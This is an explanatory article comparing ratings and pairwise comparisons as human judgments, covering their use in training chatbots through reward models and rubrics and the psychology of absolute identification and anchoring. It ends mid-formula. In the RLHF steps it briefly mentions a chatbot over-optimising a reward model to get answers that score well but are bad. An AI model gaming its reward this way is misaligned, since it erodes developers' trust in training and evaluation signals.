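# Why Relative Human Judgments Are More Reliable, and What Information They Discard

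## What is the difference between rating a thing and comparing two things?

The two basic ways to judge quality are to give one thing a score, grade or label, and to say which of two things is better. Teachers and psychologists have long used both methods. In the past decade, the choice has also come to matter to AI developers, who use human judgments to train chatbots. People often agree with each other more when they compare than when they score, but a comparison leaves out information that a score is meant to record.

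Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and it writes two answers. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and also correct, but it leaves the one warning that matters, not to use hot water, until the last line. The company behind the chatbot shows answer A to one person, who rates it 5 out of 7, and answer B to another, who rates it 6. By these ratings, B is the better answer. The company then shows both answers together to a third person, who picks A.

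The first person may hardly ever go above 5, and the second may give a 6 to anything without an obvious mistake. Each score mixes the quality of the answer with the habits of the person scoring, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone. The third person's choice avoids this problem because that person applied the same standards to both answers. But it doesn't show whether A is much better or only slightly better, or whether either answer is good enough to send to a customer.

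An absolute judgment is a judgment of one item on its own. A rating is an absolute judgment given as a number or category on a fixed scale. A relative judgment is a judgment of one item against another, such as "A is better than B", and a pairwise comparison is a relative judgment between exactly two items. Even when the task is to score one answer on its own, someone who has just read ten bad answers may well have them in mind while scoring the eleventh.

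Projects often collect both ratings and comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors rated the overall quality of single answers from 1 to 7 and ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train the model and the ratings to help evaluate the finished version.

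### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments, or judgments by different people, agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test for the job, agreed on about 77%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random choices, but well short of perfect agreement.

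Validity is how well judgments track the quality someone wants to measure, and judges can agree completely without it. Suppose five people compare two answers about how much of a painkiller to give a small child. One answer states the right dose in one plain sentence. The other has headings and a kind tone, but its dose is twice too high. None of the five knows the right dose, and all of them prefer the second answer. They agree perfectly and would probably make the same wrong choice tomorrow. Adding fifty similar judges would not help, since they would share the error. Poor reliability does limit validity, though, because when two people disagree about which answer is more accurate, at least one of them is mistaken.

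Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a dataset of lawyers' judgments of AI-written legal work, point out that people may converge on surface cues that are only loosely connected with quality, whether they rate or compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a version of this problem that is specific to AI training. If people from the same pool first train a model and then grade it, a good grade shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cares about. The InstructGPT contractors also had to guess what users wanted, because they had not written the prompts.

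So we need an outside check, such as a known right answer, to show that people judge better when they compare, because they could agree more without judging better.

### What kind of number a judgment gives

Once judgments are recorded as numbers, what we can do with those numbers depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard vocabulary for scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of British scientists had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) attributed the disagreement to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. Each kind is defined by which changes to the numbers would preserve the information they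 record.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, the numbers record only order, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. If one box holds three stones with hardness numbers 2, 3 and 10, and another holds three stones numbered 4, 4 and 4, the averages are 5 and 4, and the first box looks harder. Renumbering the hardest stone from 10 to 5 keeps all six stones in the same order, but the averages become 3.3 and 4, and the second box looks harder. An ordinal scale therefore doesn't permit averaging. It does permit the median, the middle value, which is 3 for the first box and 4 for the second under either numbering.

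An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention. The usual example is temperature in Celsius. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, so subtracting and averaging temperatures are both fine. But it is wrong to say that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

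A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length does. A plank of four metres is twice as long as one of two metres, and remains so in feet. Stevens allowed all the ordinary statistics here. What a ratio scale doesn't permit is moving the zero: add one metre to both planks and they become five and three, and the doubling has gone. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers are only names, like those on football shirts.)

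A single pairwise comparison gives ordinal information, which covers only the order of the items. Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences between them. Ratings from 1 to 7 may not be cardinal, because nothing in the procedure ensures that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, yet people routinely average them as if they were. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was, strictly, illegitimate. He tolerated it in practice because it often led to fruitful results, and he noted that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal.

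Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the scheme to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that people who do so ignore criticisms as old as the scheme itself. Stevens's own list of permitted statistics also changed. In 1946 he held that rank-order correlation, a measure of how well two orderings match, needs an interval scale, but the later version of his table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* puts it with the ordinal statistics. However the dispute over which statistics to forbid is resolved, anyone who subtracts one rating from another and attaches meaning to the result needs some reason to think that the steps are equal.

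### How comparisons train an AI system

Human comparisons became important in AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as "be helpful". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes a basic recipe that starts from a language model already able to follow a user's question. The remaining steps are roughly as follows, with details from InstructGPT.

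1. People choose between responses. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was a quick way to gather a lot of them.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and one answer and puts out one number. They adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the answers people rejected. The usual rule for this is the Bradley-Terry model, on which a bigger gap between two scores means a more lopsided choice.
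3. Developers train the chatbot towards higher scores. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it began, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment and a chatbot that pushes hard enough on it can end up with answers that score well and are bad.

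The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Reward modeling turns relative judgments into absolute scores. People said only which of two answers was better, but the reward model scores each answer on its own, and training then uses the size of that score.

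The choice to ask for comparisons goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who worked with simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They chose comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They showed people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. People could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 900 such answers, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a scoring rule by hand.

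That claim about reliability is based on experience, and the paper doesn't measure how consistent people were under each method. Christiano and colleagues did run a related test, in which they replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and trained on those totals. A program computed the totals without error, so the test compared two ways of fitting a model to perfect data and didn't measure human consistency. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently ahead. There were therefore two possible reasons to prefer comparisons from the start, that people make them more consistently and that models learn from them more easily, and the test bears only on the second.

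Yang and colleagues trace the idea that people distinguish between two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work. Later AI developers largely kept to comparisons. According to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they avoided asking people for cardinal judgments because they worried that these would be noisy, poorly calibrated and mentally demanding.

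### Comparisons, ratings and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Developers collecting human preferences for training still usually ask for comparisons, and Lambert describes ratings as something they mostly gather on the side. Comparisons often also record how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early project at the AI company Anthropic used eight points with no tie, but trained its reward model only on which answer won. Ordinary users supply both kinds of judgment too. On the public site Arena, they pick the better of two answers, while a thumbs-up button under a single answer collects an absolute judgment.

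AI models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. AI judges can therefore be very reliable, in the sense used above, while making the same mistake every time.

The newer method is the rubric, a list of criteria with points. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 1 and an answer meets only the first two, it gets 8 points out of 9. A rubric score is thus an absolute judgment broken into smaller ones. Whether this helps must depend a good deal on the criteria. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the answer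 includes exactly five, which anyone can count. Another is that it "shows thoughtful selection", which brings back the difficulty of scoring a thing on its own.

Rubrics spread because developers wanted to extend a kind of training used in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and no human preference is needed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to apply this approach to open-ended tasks, though one that depends heavily on whoever or whatever checks the criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek instead uses training data built around rubrics and the model itself as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations.

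Others combine the two methods. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, reads two answers together and writes out their strengths and weaknesses. It then rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward comes from the ratings, and the ranking score is used only to break ties. If both answers get a 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first answer moves up to 5.5 and the second down to 2.5. Because the judge sees both answers throughout, it doesn't rate either one in isolation.

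The same system shows how much more work comparisons can take. Rating sixteen answers to one prompt takes sixteen ratings, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. NVIDIA's engineers reduced this to sixteen by arranging the answers in a ring and comparing each with the next. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they went back to comparing every pair to get a better training signal.

Tests of finished AI systems are just as divided between rating and comparing. BigLaw Bench, which covers legal work, uses rubrics, while GDPval, which covers a wider range of professional work, uses comparisons. Yang and colleagues observe that the people who build such tests rarely justify their choice of method.

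The extra reliability of comparisons might come from the act of comparing, or from something that tends to accompany it, such as the lack of a scale that people can use in different ways, or a larger number of judgments per item. If one of these accompanying features is the cause, ratings could perhaps have it too.

A comparison records which of two things is better but not by how much, and whether that loss matters depends on how the comparison is used. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. Model B wins on two prompts through small improvements in style, while model A wins on the third by removing a dangerous medical error. Even if all three comparisons are perfectly reliable, a count of wins favours model B.

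## How many levels can people identify when they judge one thing at a time?

Asking someone for a rating from 1 to 7 assumes that a person can look at one thing and place it on one of seven levels. Psychologists have tested that ability for more than a century, mostly with tones, lines and salt water. These are much simpler than a chatbot's answers, but the experimenter knows which tone is playing and can check whether the person identified it correctly. Opinions about writing usually can't be checked against a known answer.

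In the standard task, called absolute identification, a person hears or sees one of several known levels of a single quality and has to name the level. For example, the person might hear one of ten tones that differ only in loudness and have to say which one it was.

1. The experimenter plays the ten tones from softest to loudest and tells the listener their labels, 1 to 10.
2. The experimenter picks one of the ten at random and plays it on its own, and the listener answers with a number.
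3. The listener learns the correct number.
4. Another tone follows, and so on for a few hundred rounds.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment by Pollack in which listeners identified tones by pitch, one at a time. When there were only two or three different tones, listeners never confused them, and with four they rarely did. With five or more they made frequent mistakes, and with fourteen they made many, although the tones ranged from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second.

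### Counting levels in bits

Percent correct is hard to compare across experiments because getting 60% right is easier with three tones than with ten. Researchers therefore use information transmitted, which is how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, measured in bits. Transmitting n bits is equivalent to perfectly identifying 2^n equally likely levels, so one bit corresponds to two tones, two bits to four, and three bits to eight.

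To calculate how much information a listener's answers transmit, we take our uncertainty about the tone before the listener answers and subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely tones, the uncertainty beforehand is 2 bits. Suppose a listener names each tone correctly 80% of the time, and the errors spread evenly over the other three labels, at about 6.7% each. When this listener answers "3", there is an 80% chance that the tone was 3 and a 6.7% chance for each of the others. To find the remaining uncertainty, we multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add the results. The correct tone contributes 0.8 × log₂(1.25), or 0.26 bits, and the other three together contribute 0.2 × log₂(15), or 0.78 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 1.04 bits, so the listener transmits 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 bits.

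A listener who correctly identifies which of four tones was played 80% of the time gives us slightly less information than one who only sorts tones into soft and loud but never makes a mistake.

Information transmitted measures how consistently answers go with stimuli, whether or not the answers are correct. A listener who always calls tone 1 "2", tone 2 "3", tone 3 "4" and tone 4 "1" is never right but still transmits the full 2 bits. The measure is therefore closer to reliability than to validity, and one rater's consistent harshness or leniency does not reduce it by itself. The figure falls when researchers pool answers from people who use the labels differently, and Miller warned that some of the figures in the article were probably a little low for that reason.

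*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects the limits researchers had found for fifteen qualities. The table shows some of these limits, and its last column gives 2 raised to the power of each one.

| Quality | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Sweetness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
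| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Position of a pointer on a scale | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9.2 to 14.9 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7.0 to 22.6 |

The decimals aren't very reliable. For the same experiment on salt, Miller reports 1.9 bits, while Stewart and colleagues list 1.7. Miller averaged the figures available in 1956 and got 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

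Two of the highest figures come from judgments that are arguably relative. Someone reading a pointer's position between two scale markers can see both markers, and someone judging the angle of a line can probably compare it with an imagined vertical line. People have no similar reference for loudness, saltiness or smell, and they can identify between three and five levels of each.

### Why the limit isn't a limit of hearing

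Spreading the tones further apart helps while neighbouring tones are hard to tell apart, but after that it makes little further difference. When Pollack changed the range of pitches by a factor of about 20, the information transmitted changed by only a small percentage. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance was almost the same for tones from 420 to 563 cycles per second as for tones from 363 to 652. Combining two easy sets doesn't get round the limit either. Miller points out that a listener who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another can't identify all ten when the experimenter mixes them.

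In perhaps the clearest case, from Lacouture and Marley in 1995, people told stimuli 5 and 6 apart almost perfectly when those two were the whole set. They identified them much less accurately when the two sat in the middle of a larger set. The stimuli hadn't changed, so the loss of accuracy must arise after people perceive the stimulus and before they choose its number.

This is the best reason from laboratory work to expect scores to be cruder than comparisons. A reader who sees two answers together may find them plainly different, yet give them the same score, or scores in the wrong order, when judging them on different days. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, though, because it didn't test whether seeing both stimuli together would have helped. Even when the set had only two stimuli, people saw one at a time and labeled it, which is still an absolute judgment. The task became harder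 because there were more possible answers.

People also identify the smallest and largest stimuli best and the middle ones worst, which psychologists call the bow effect after the shape of the graph. Much of the effect arises because answers at the ends of the scale can be wrong in only one direction. A listener who hears the softest tone as softer than it was will still correctly answer "1", but the same misjudgment of a middle tone produces an error. When Weber, Green and Luce corrected for this, the bow became much shallower. Stewart and colleagues found the bow even among people who tended to avoid the end labels, so a preference for those labels can't be its only cause.

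The third regularity is awkward for anyone who thinks of a rating as a fact about one item. Answers drift towards the previous stimulus. In Ward and Lockhead's 1970 experiment on loudness, listeners overestimated a tone that followed a louder one and underestimated a tone that followed a softer one, and the error grew with the distance between the two. Stimuli from two or more rounds earlier had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of sequence. (The same drift towards the last stimulus appears in magnitude estimation, where people assign numbers in proportion to how strong each stimulus seems.)

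Part of this drift has nothing to do with perception. Ward and Lockhead also ran the task without stimuli, so people could only guess a number and then learn the "correct" one. The guesses leaned towards the number people had just learned.

The previous stimulus can make a judgment more accurate as well as less. In 1982, Luce, Nosofsky and colleagues controlled the order of tones so that each was at most one step from the last in one condition and at least four steps away in another. Listeners distinguished neighbouring levels best when the steps were small, less well when the order was random, and worst when the steps were large. They seem to have used the last tone as a reference, which helped more when it was close to the new tone.

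### Are absolute judgments relative underneath?

Stewart and colleagues proposed that people have no lasting memory of how loud "a 7" is. In their relative judgment model, a listener remembers the last tone and its correct label, judges how many steps louder or softer the new tone is, and adjusts the label by that amount. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one seems three steps louder, the listener answers 7.

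Two imperfections in this process account for most of the findings. The first is that the judged difference contains traces of earlier differences. Suppose, for illustration, that nine tenths of it comes from the current pair of tones and one tenth from the pair before. If the tones run 5, 2, 8, the latest difference is +6 and the one before it was −3, so the listener senses a difference of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 3, or 5.1 steps. Adding this to the preceding 2 gives an answer of about 7.1, which is closer to 2 than the correct answer of 8 is. If the first tone had been 9 instead of 5, the earlier difference would have been −7 and the answer about 6.7, so a higher tone two rounds back pushes the answer down. The same assumption therefore produces both the drift towards the last stimulus and the weaker push away from earlier ones.

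The other imperfection is that listeners have a fixed capacity for turning a judged difference into a label. If the previous tone was a 5, a louder one must be from 6 to 10, but if it was a 1, a louder one could be anything from 2 to 10, so the listener has to spread the same capacity over nine labels instead of five. Because the limit is on assigning labels, moving the tones further apart does little to raise it.

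Most rival models assume that the listener has a lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. In some, the listener remembers boundaries that divide loudness into categories. In others, the listener stores an example of each tone with its label, or remembers only the two ends of the range and places each new tone between them. The simplest boundary model explains why adding tones leads to errors, since the boundaries get closer together while the noise in hearing stays the same. But it wrongly predicts that spreading the tones out should fix the problem, so its defenders had to add noise that grows with the range. Stewart and colleagues complained that the defenders gave no psychological reason for this added noise.

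*Is absolute identification always relative?* (Brown, Marley and Lacouture, 2007) reports a wrong prediction by the relative model. (This is Scott Brown, not Gordon Brown, who helped invent the model.) With its published settings, the model predicts poor accuracy when a very large stimulus follows a very small one, or the reverse, because so many labels are possible. But in an experiment on line length, people were unusually accurate after the largest jumps. The critics found settings that fitted this result better, but those settings made other predictions wrong.

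In his reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart checked three more data sets and found the same pattern in all of them, which strengthened the critics' observation. He argued that the original model does predict higher accuracy after large jumps when researchers fit it to each individual response, though the predicted rise is too small. A modified version came closer by assuming that people sometimes judge a stimulus against the one from two rounds ago, if that one is much nearer. After a 9 and then a 1, for example, they would judge a 10 against the 9.

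If, as that repair assumes, people can remember magnitudes from two rounds back, they might also remember them from three or ten rounds back. Stewart acknowledged that a model with no limit on how far back people can remember would amount to one with long-term memory for magnitudes. On this view, the relative and absolute models are two ends of a continuum and differ in how long a memory of a magnitude lasts.

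The opposing side made a similar concession. In 2008, Brown, Marley, Donkin and Heathcote published a model, SAMBA, in which people remember the ends of the range, place each stimulus between them, and build up support for each possible answer until one reaches a threshold. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, judged that SAMBA covers more of the findings than any other model, including response times, which the relative model leaves out. But people are especially accurate when a stimulus repeats, and to match this, SAMBA's designers had to let the previous stimulus replace one of the remembered ends. This happened on 62.5% of rounds in their fit to one data set.

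Unevenly spaced stimuli provided a further test. When there is a large gap in the middle of the range, people get better at identifying the stimuli on either side of it. A listener who knows only the last stimulus and the difference from it can't convert that difference into a number of steps without knowing where the gap is. In *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, Stewart and Matthews (2009) accepted that people need long-term knowledge of how the categories are arranged, but argued that this needn't include a stored magnitude for each label. Guest and colleagues note that the two camps disagree about what to call such knowledge, and it is unclear what experiment would settle that.

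Guest and colleagues took a more direct approach and asked people to report the relative judgments themselves. Sixteen students saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, with each length 16% longer than the next shorter one. For every line, they said how many sizes it was from the previous line, from 0 to 7, ignoring direction. When the line was the same as the previous one, only 35% of their answers were correct, against 12.5% for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on the larger jumps. People who identified the same lines in a separate experiment did much better. If people relied on these jump judgments to identify lines, they should have identified them less accurately than they did, and their errors should have followed a different pattern.

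The result counts against the model, but it isn't conclusive. People may be unable to report a process that works automatically, and the students learned only the size of each jump, not which line they had just seen. Guest and colleagues raise both objections themselves, but conclude that people use relative judgment on only a few rounds, if any.

The students had to remember a line that was no longer on the screen and then count steps of difference. People choosing the better of two answers shown side by side need to do neither, so their title should not be read as evidence against pairwise comparison. The experiment is more relevant to asking people how much better one thing is than another, and its results are discouraging for that use.

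In a companion experiment, 21 people saw one line in the centre of the screen and all eight possible lines around it, and had to find the match. They were more accurate than when they relied on memory, but still far from perfect, and they were again least accurate on the middle lengths. This suggests that showing a judge examples of each level would remove some of the error, but a fair amount would remain.

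More recently, Chandrasekaran, Srinivasan and Srivastava proposed in *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification* that people store past comparisons and use them later. Their simulations reproduce several findings that one side or the other had struggled to explain, although they needed an extra assumption for the gap. The evidence so far favours a mixture of lasting memory and comparison with recent items. Either way, someone who scores a single item is comparing it with something that the person who set the task did not choose and can't see.

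### What practice changes

For decades, researchers believed that practice hardly increases the number of levels people can identify. In *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009) list cases where practice helped little. Hartman trained people on pitch for eight weeks, and they improved very slowly. Weber, Green and Luce ran 12,000 trials with only six loudness levels and paid people for doing well. Accuracy rose by 8.5%. Robert Nosofsky, who studied the task, spent days practising with tones in a soundproof booth and got hardly any better.

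*Learning in a unidimensional absolute identification task* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2004) then reported that practice greatly improved people's ability to identify line lengths. Three people, two of whom had co-written the paper, practised with 30 lengths, and their average accuracy rose from 42% to 70%. Dodds and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve people who had no stake in the result. Over ten sessions, the information they transmitted rose by 0.76 bits in one condition and by 0.84 bits in the other, which is equivalent to identifying about 1.8 times as many levels. The researchers suspected that people were using the edge of the monitor as a ruler, so they tested six more in a dark room, with pairs of dots instead of lines. These people learned more slowly but still gained 0.55 bits.

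The same group ran a larger set of experiments, published in full in 2011. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2010) report in *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* that after about ten hours of practice, the best performers reached the equivalent of 17.5 levels out of 36. Fewer than half of the participants (22 of 58) got past nine levels, the top of Miller's range.

The old limit might still hold if people perceive lines as differing in more than length, since learners could then find extra cues. Dodds and colleagues tested this by having 27 students rate how similar pairs of lines looked. One underlying dimension could account for the ratings, though the method wasn't precise enough to rule out two. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues reported in *Stimulus-specific learning* (2011) that practice can also disturb the bow effect. According to Guest and colleagues, the 2011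 research found that practice weakened the tendency of judgments to shift away from earlier stimuli, but not their tendency to shift towards the one immediately before.

These results don't transfer easily to people who rate text for a living. In the 2009 experiments, each person saw each line about 200 times and learned the true answer every time they got it wrong. Raters usually can't be corrected this way, because nobody has established the true score of the text they rate. A company can train raters on examples its staff have scored, and this may well bring the raters' scores closer together. But the raters would then be learning how the staff use the scale, and the staff could be misjudging quality.

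### From tones to answers

All these experiments vary one quality, but a chatbot's answers vary in dozens. Miller saw this difficulty, since people recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words without trouble. The likely explanation was that faces and words differ in many ways. Miller collected the few experiments that had varied two qualities at the same time. If people could judge each quality as well as when it varied alone, their limit for both together would be the sum of the separate limits, but the measured limit was well below that sum.

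| What people identified | Separate limits added together | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a dot in a square | 6.5 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Saltiness and sweetness of a solution | 3.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Loudness and pitch of a tone | 4.8 bits | 3.1 bits |

Pollack and Ficks varied six qualities of a tone, including pitch, loudness, duration and direction. Each quality had five possible values, which made 15,625 different tones, and listeners judged each quality separately. Their answers transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to identifying about 150 tones, far more than the five or six people can identify when only one quality varies. But that is only 1.2 bits per quality, enough to distinguish a little more than two levels of each, out of five. Miller wrote that people can make "relatively crude judgments of several things simultaneously".

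Something similar may happen when a developer asks people to score each answer for accuracy, helpfulness, tone and safety in one pass. Together, the scores should give more information than an overall score would, but each may be less precise than if it were the only one requested. This extrapolates from experiments with brief sounds, whereas a reader can reread a text as often as they like. More time helped a little in the laboratory. When judging line length, people transmitted 2.6 bits if they saw the line for a fortieth of a second and 3.0 bits if they saw it for five seconds.

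There is also evidence that complex stimuli behave qualitatively differently from simple ones. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* compares lines with letters, using a statistical model to estimate how far apart the items seem to the person. It reports that as the set grew, lines became harder to tell apart, as we would expect from the limit, but letters became easier.

Texts are more like letters than like tones, and the limit surely doesn't apply to recognizing them, since an editor can know hundreds of essays individually. But to score a text's quality, a rater has to decide how much each of its many qualities matters and combine them into a single position on a line from bad to good. The listeners in Pollack and Ficks's experiment could give six answers about each tone, while the rater can give only one number. Miller's figures don't show that people can divide that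 line more finely when the things on it are complicated, and weighing one quality against another gives people a further way to be inconsistent.

None of these experiments asked people how good a paragraph was, so we can't apply the number of levels to judgments of writing. The need for a reference seems most likely to carry over. Someone who scores an essay needs some idea of what a 4 and a 5 look like, and that idea will presumably be at least as vague as the listeners' idea of how loud tones 4 and 5 were, even though the listeners had heard the right answer many times.

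### Seven points or a hundred?

A 7-point scale can transmit at most log₂(7), or 2.8 bits, and a 100-point scale at most 6.6 bits. The dimensions in Miller's survey averaged 2.6 bits. If people could judge overall quality about that finely, they could distinguish about six levels, nearly as many as a 7-point scale offers but far fewer than a 100-point scale does. Miller remarked that psychologists had long preferred seven points because finer categories seemed to add little, and he thought the results for pitch supported that view.

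Hake and Garner tested the question directly by asking people to judge the position of a pointer. One group could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while another could use only the positions that actually occurred. Both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits, so the additional numbers neither helped nor hurt. By the same reasoning, the difference between a 73 and a 71 from one person on one occasion probably isn't worth acting on. The 100-point scale makes the scores look more exact than they are, but it doesn't make the person's judgment worse.

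A seven-point scale doesn't guarantee seven usable levels either. Raters who give only 5s, 6s and 7s can transmit at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, per rating. The limit on how many levels people can identify applies to one judgment by one person. If twenty people rate each answer and their errors are partly independent, the average can separate answers that no single rating could. Averaging should also largely cancel the influence of the previous item if each person sees the answers in a different random order. A fine scale is therefore easier to justify when many ratings of each answer will be averaged than when only one is collected.

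Despite this limit, a single absolute judgment can carry more information than a comparison. A choice between two answers can transmit at most one bit because it has only two outcomes, and if the chooser is right 80% of the time, it transmits only 0.28 bits. A listener who identifies loudness at 2.2 bits transmits about eight times that much per judgment. But the two judgments answer different questions. The listener is placing a tone within the whole range, while the chooser may be deciding between two answers so close in quality that they might well have received the same score if judged separately.

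## Why do the numbers people assign depend on context and on the rater?

People can identify only a limited number of levels, which restricts how finely one person can judge. Ratings can also change when the item hasn't. They depend on numbers the rater has recently seen, the other items in the batch, the item rated just before, and who is rating. Averaging many ratings reduces some of this variation, but it doesn't remove a shift that all the raters share.

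### Numbers the rater has already seen

An anchor is a value that pulls later judgments towards it. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

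Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown, adjust it in the right direction, and stop too early. If so, a starting point that people work out for themselves should have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few steps give a larger result in descending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for descending order and 512 for ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

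*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Anchoring appeared in every sample, on all four questions. On average, people who read that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants estimated its population at about 1 million, while people who read that it has fewer than 5 million estimated about 3 million. Depending on the question, the two groups differed by between 1.2 and 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

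People could reasonably have taken these anchors as hints, though, since both statements about Chicago are true and nobody would be likely to mention 5 million in connection with a small city. The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the number plainly has nothing to do with the question. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect, about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or one that people merely happened to see. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, less informative anchors also had weaker effects, and people who felt they knew more about the subject were less influenced.

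The prices people assign to goods also depend on context. In early experiments, people who first considered a high arbitrary price valued goods at two or three times as much as people who first considered a low one. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of this kind and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early reports. In an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Those whose rolled prices were in the highest fifth asked for only 7% more than those whose rolled prices were in the lowest fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

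In a rating task, an unrelated number on the screen is therefore probably a minor concern. A previous reviewer's score or a slider that starts at 70 is a bigger concern, because raters may take it as a hint about the right answer.

People can also take the scale as a hint. Klein and colleagues also repeated a 1985 experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. For some, the options ran from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours. For others, they ran from under two and a half hours to over four and a half. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. The difference was about half a standard deviation, the same as in the original experiment. People seem to have inferred from the options how much television is normal. A person deciding whether an answer is "good" or "very good" has even more reason to look to the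 labels for guidance, because that judgment can't be checked as hours of television can.

### The rest of the batch

Ratings also depend on what else the rater is judging. Under range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in the 1960s, people compromise between two ways of using a scale. One is to divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal parts, one for each category. The other is to use every category about equally often. These aims conflict if most of the items are bad, because equal division would put most of them in the bottom categories.

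Let J be the judgment of an item, from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. Then

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

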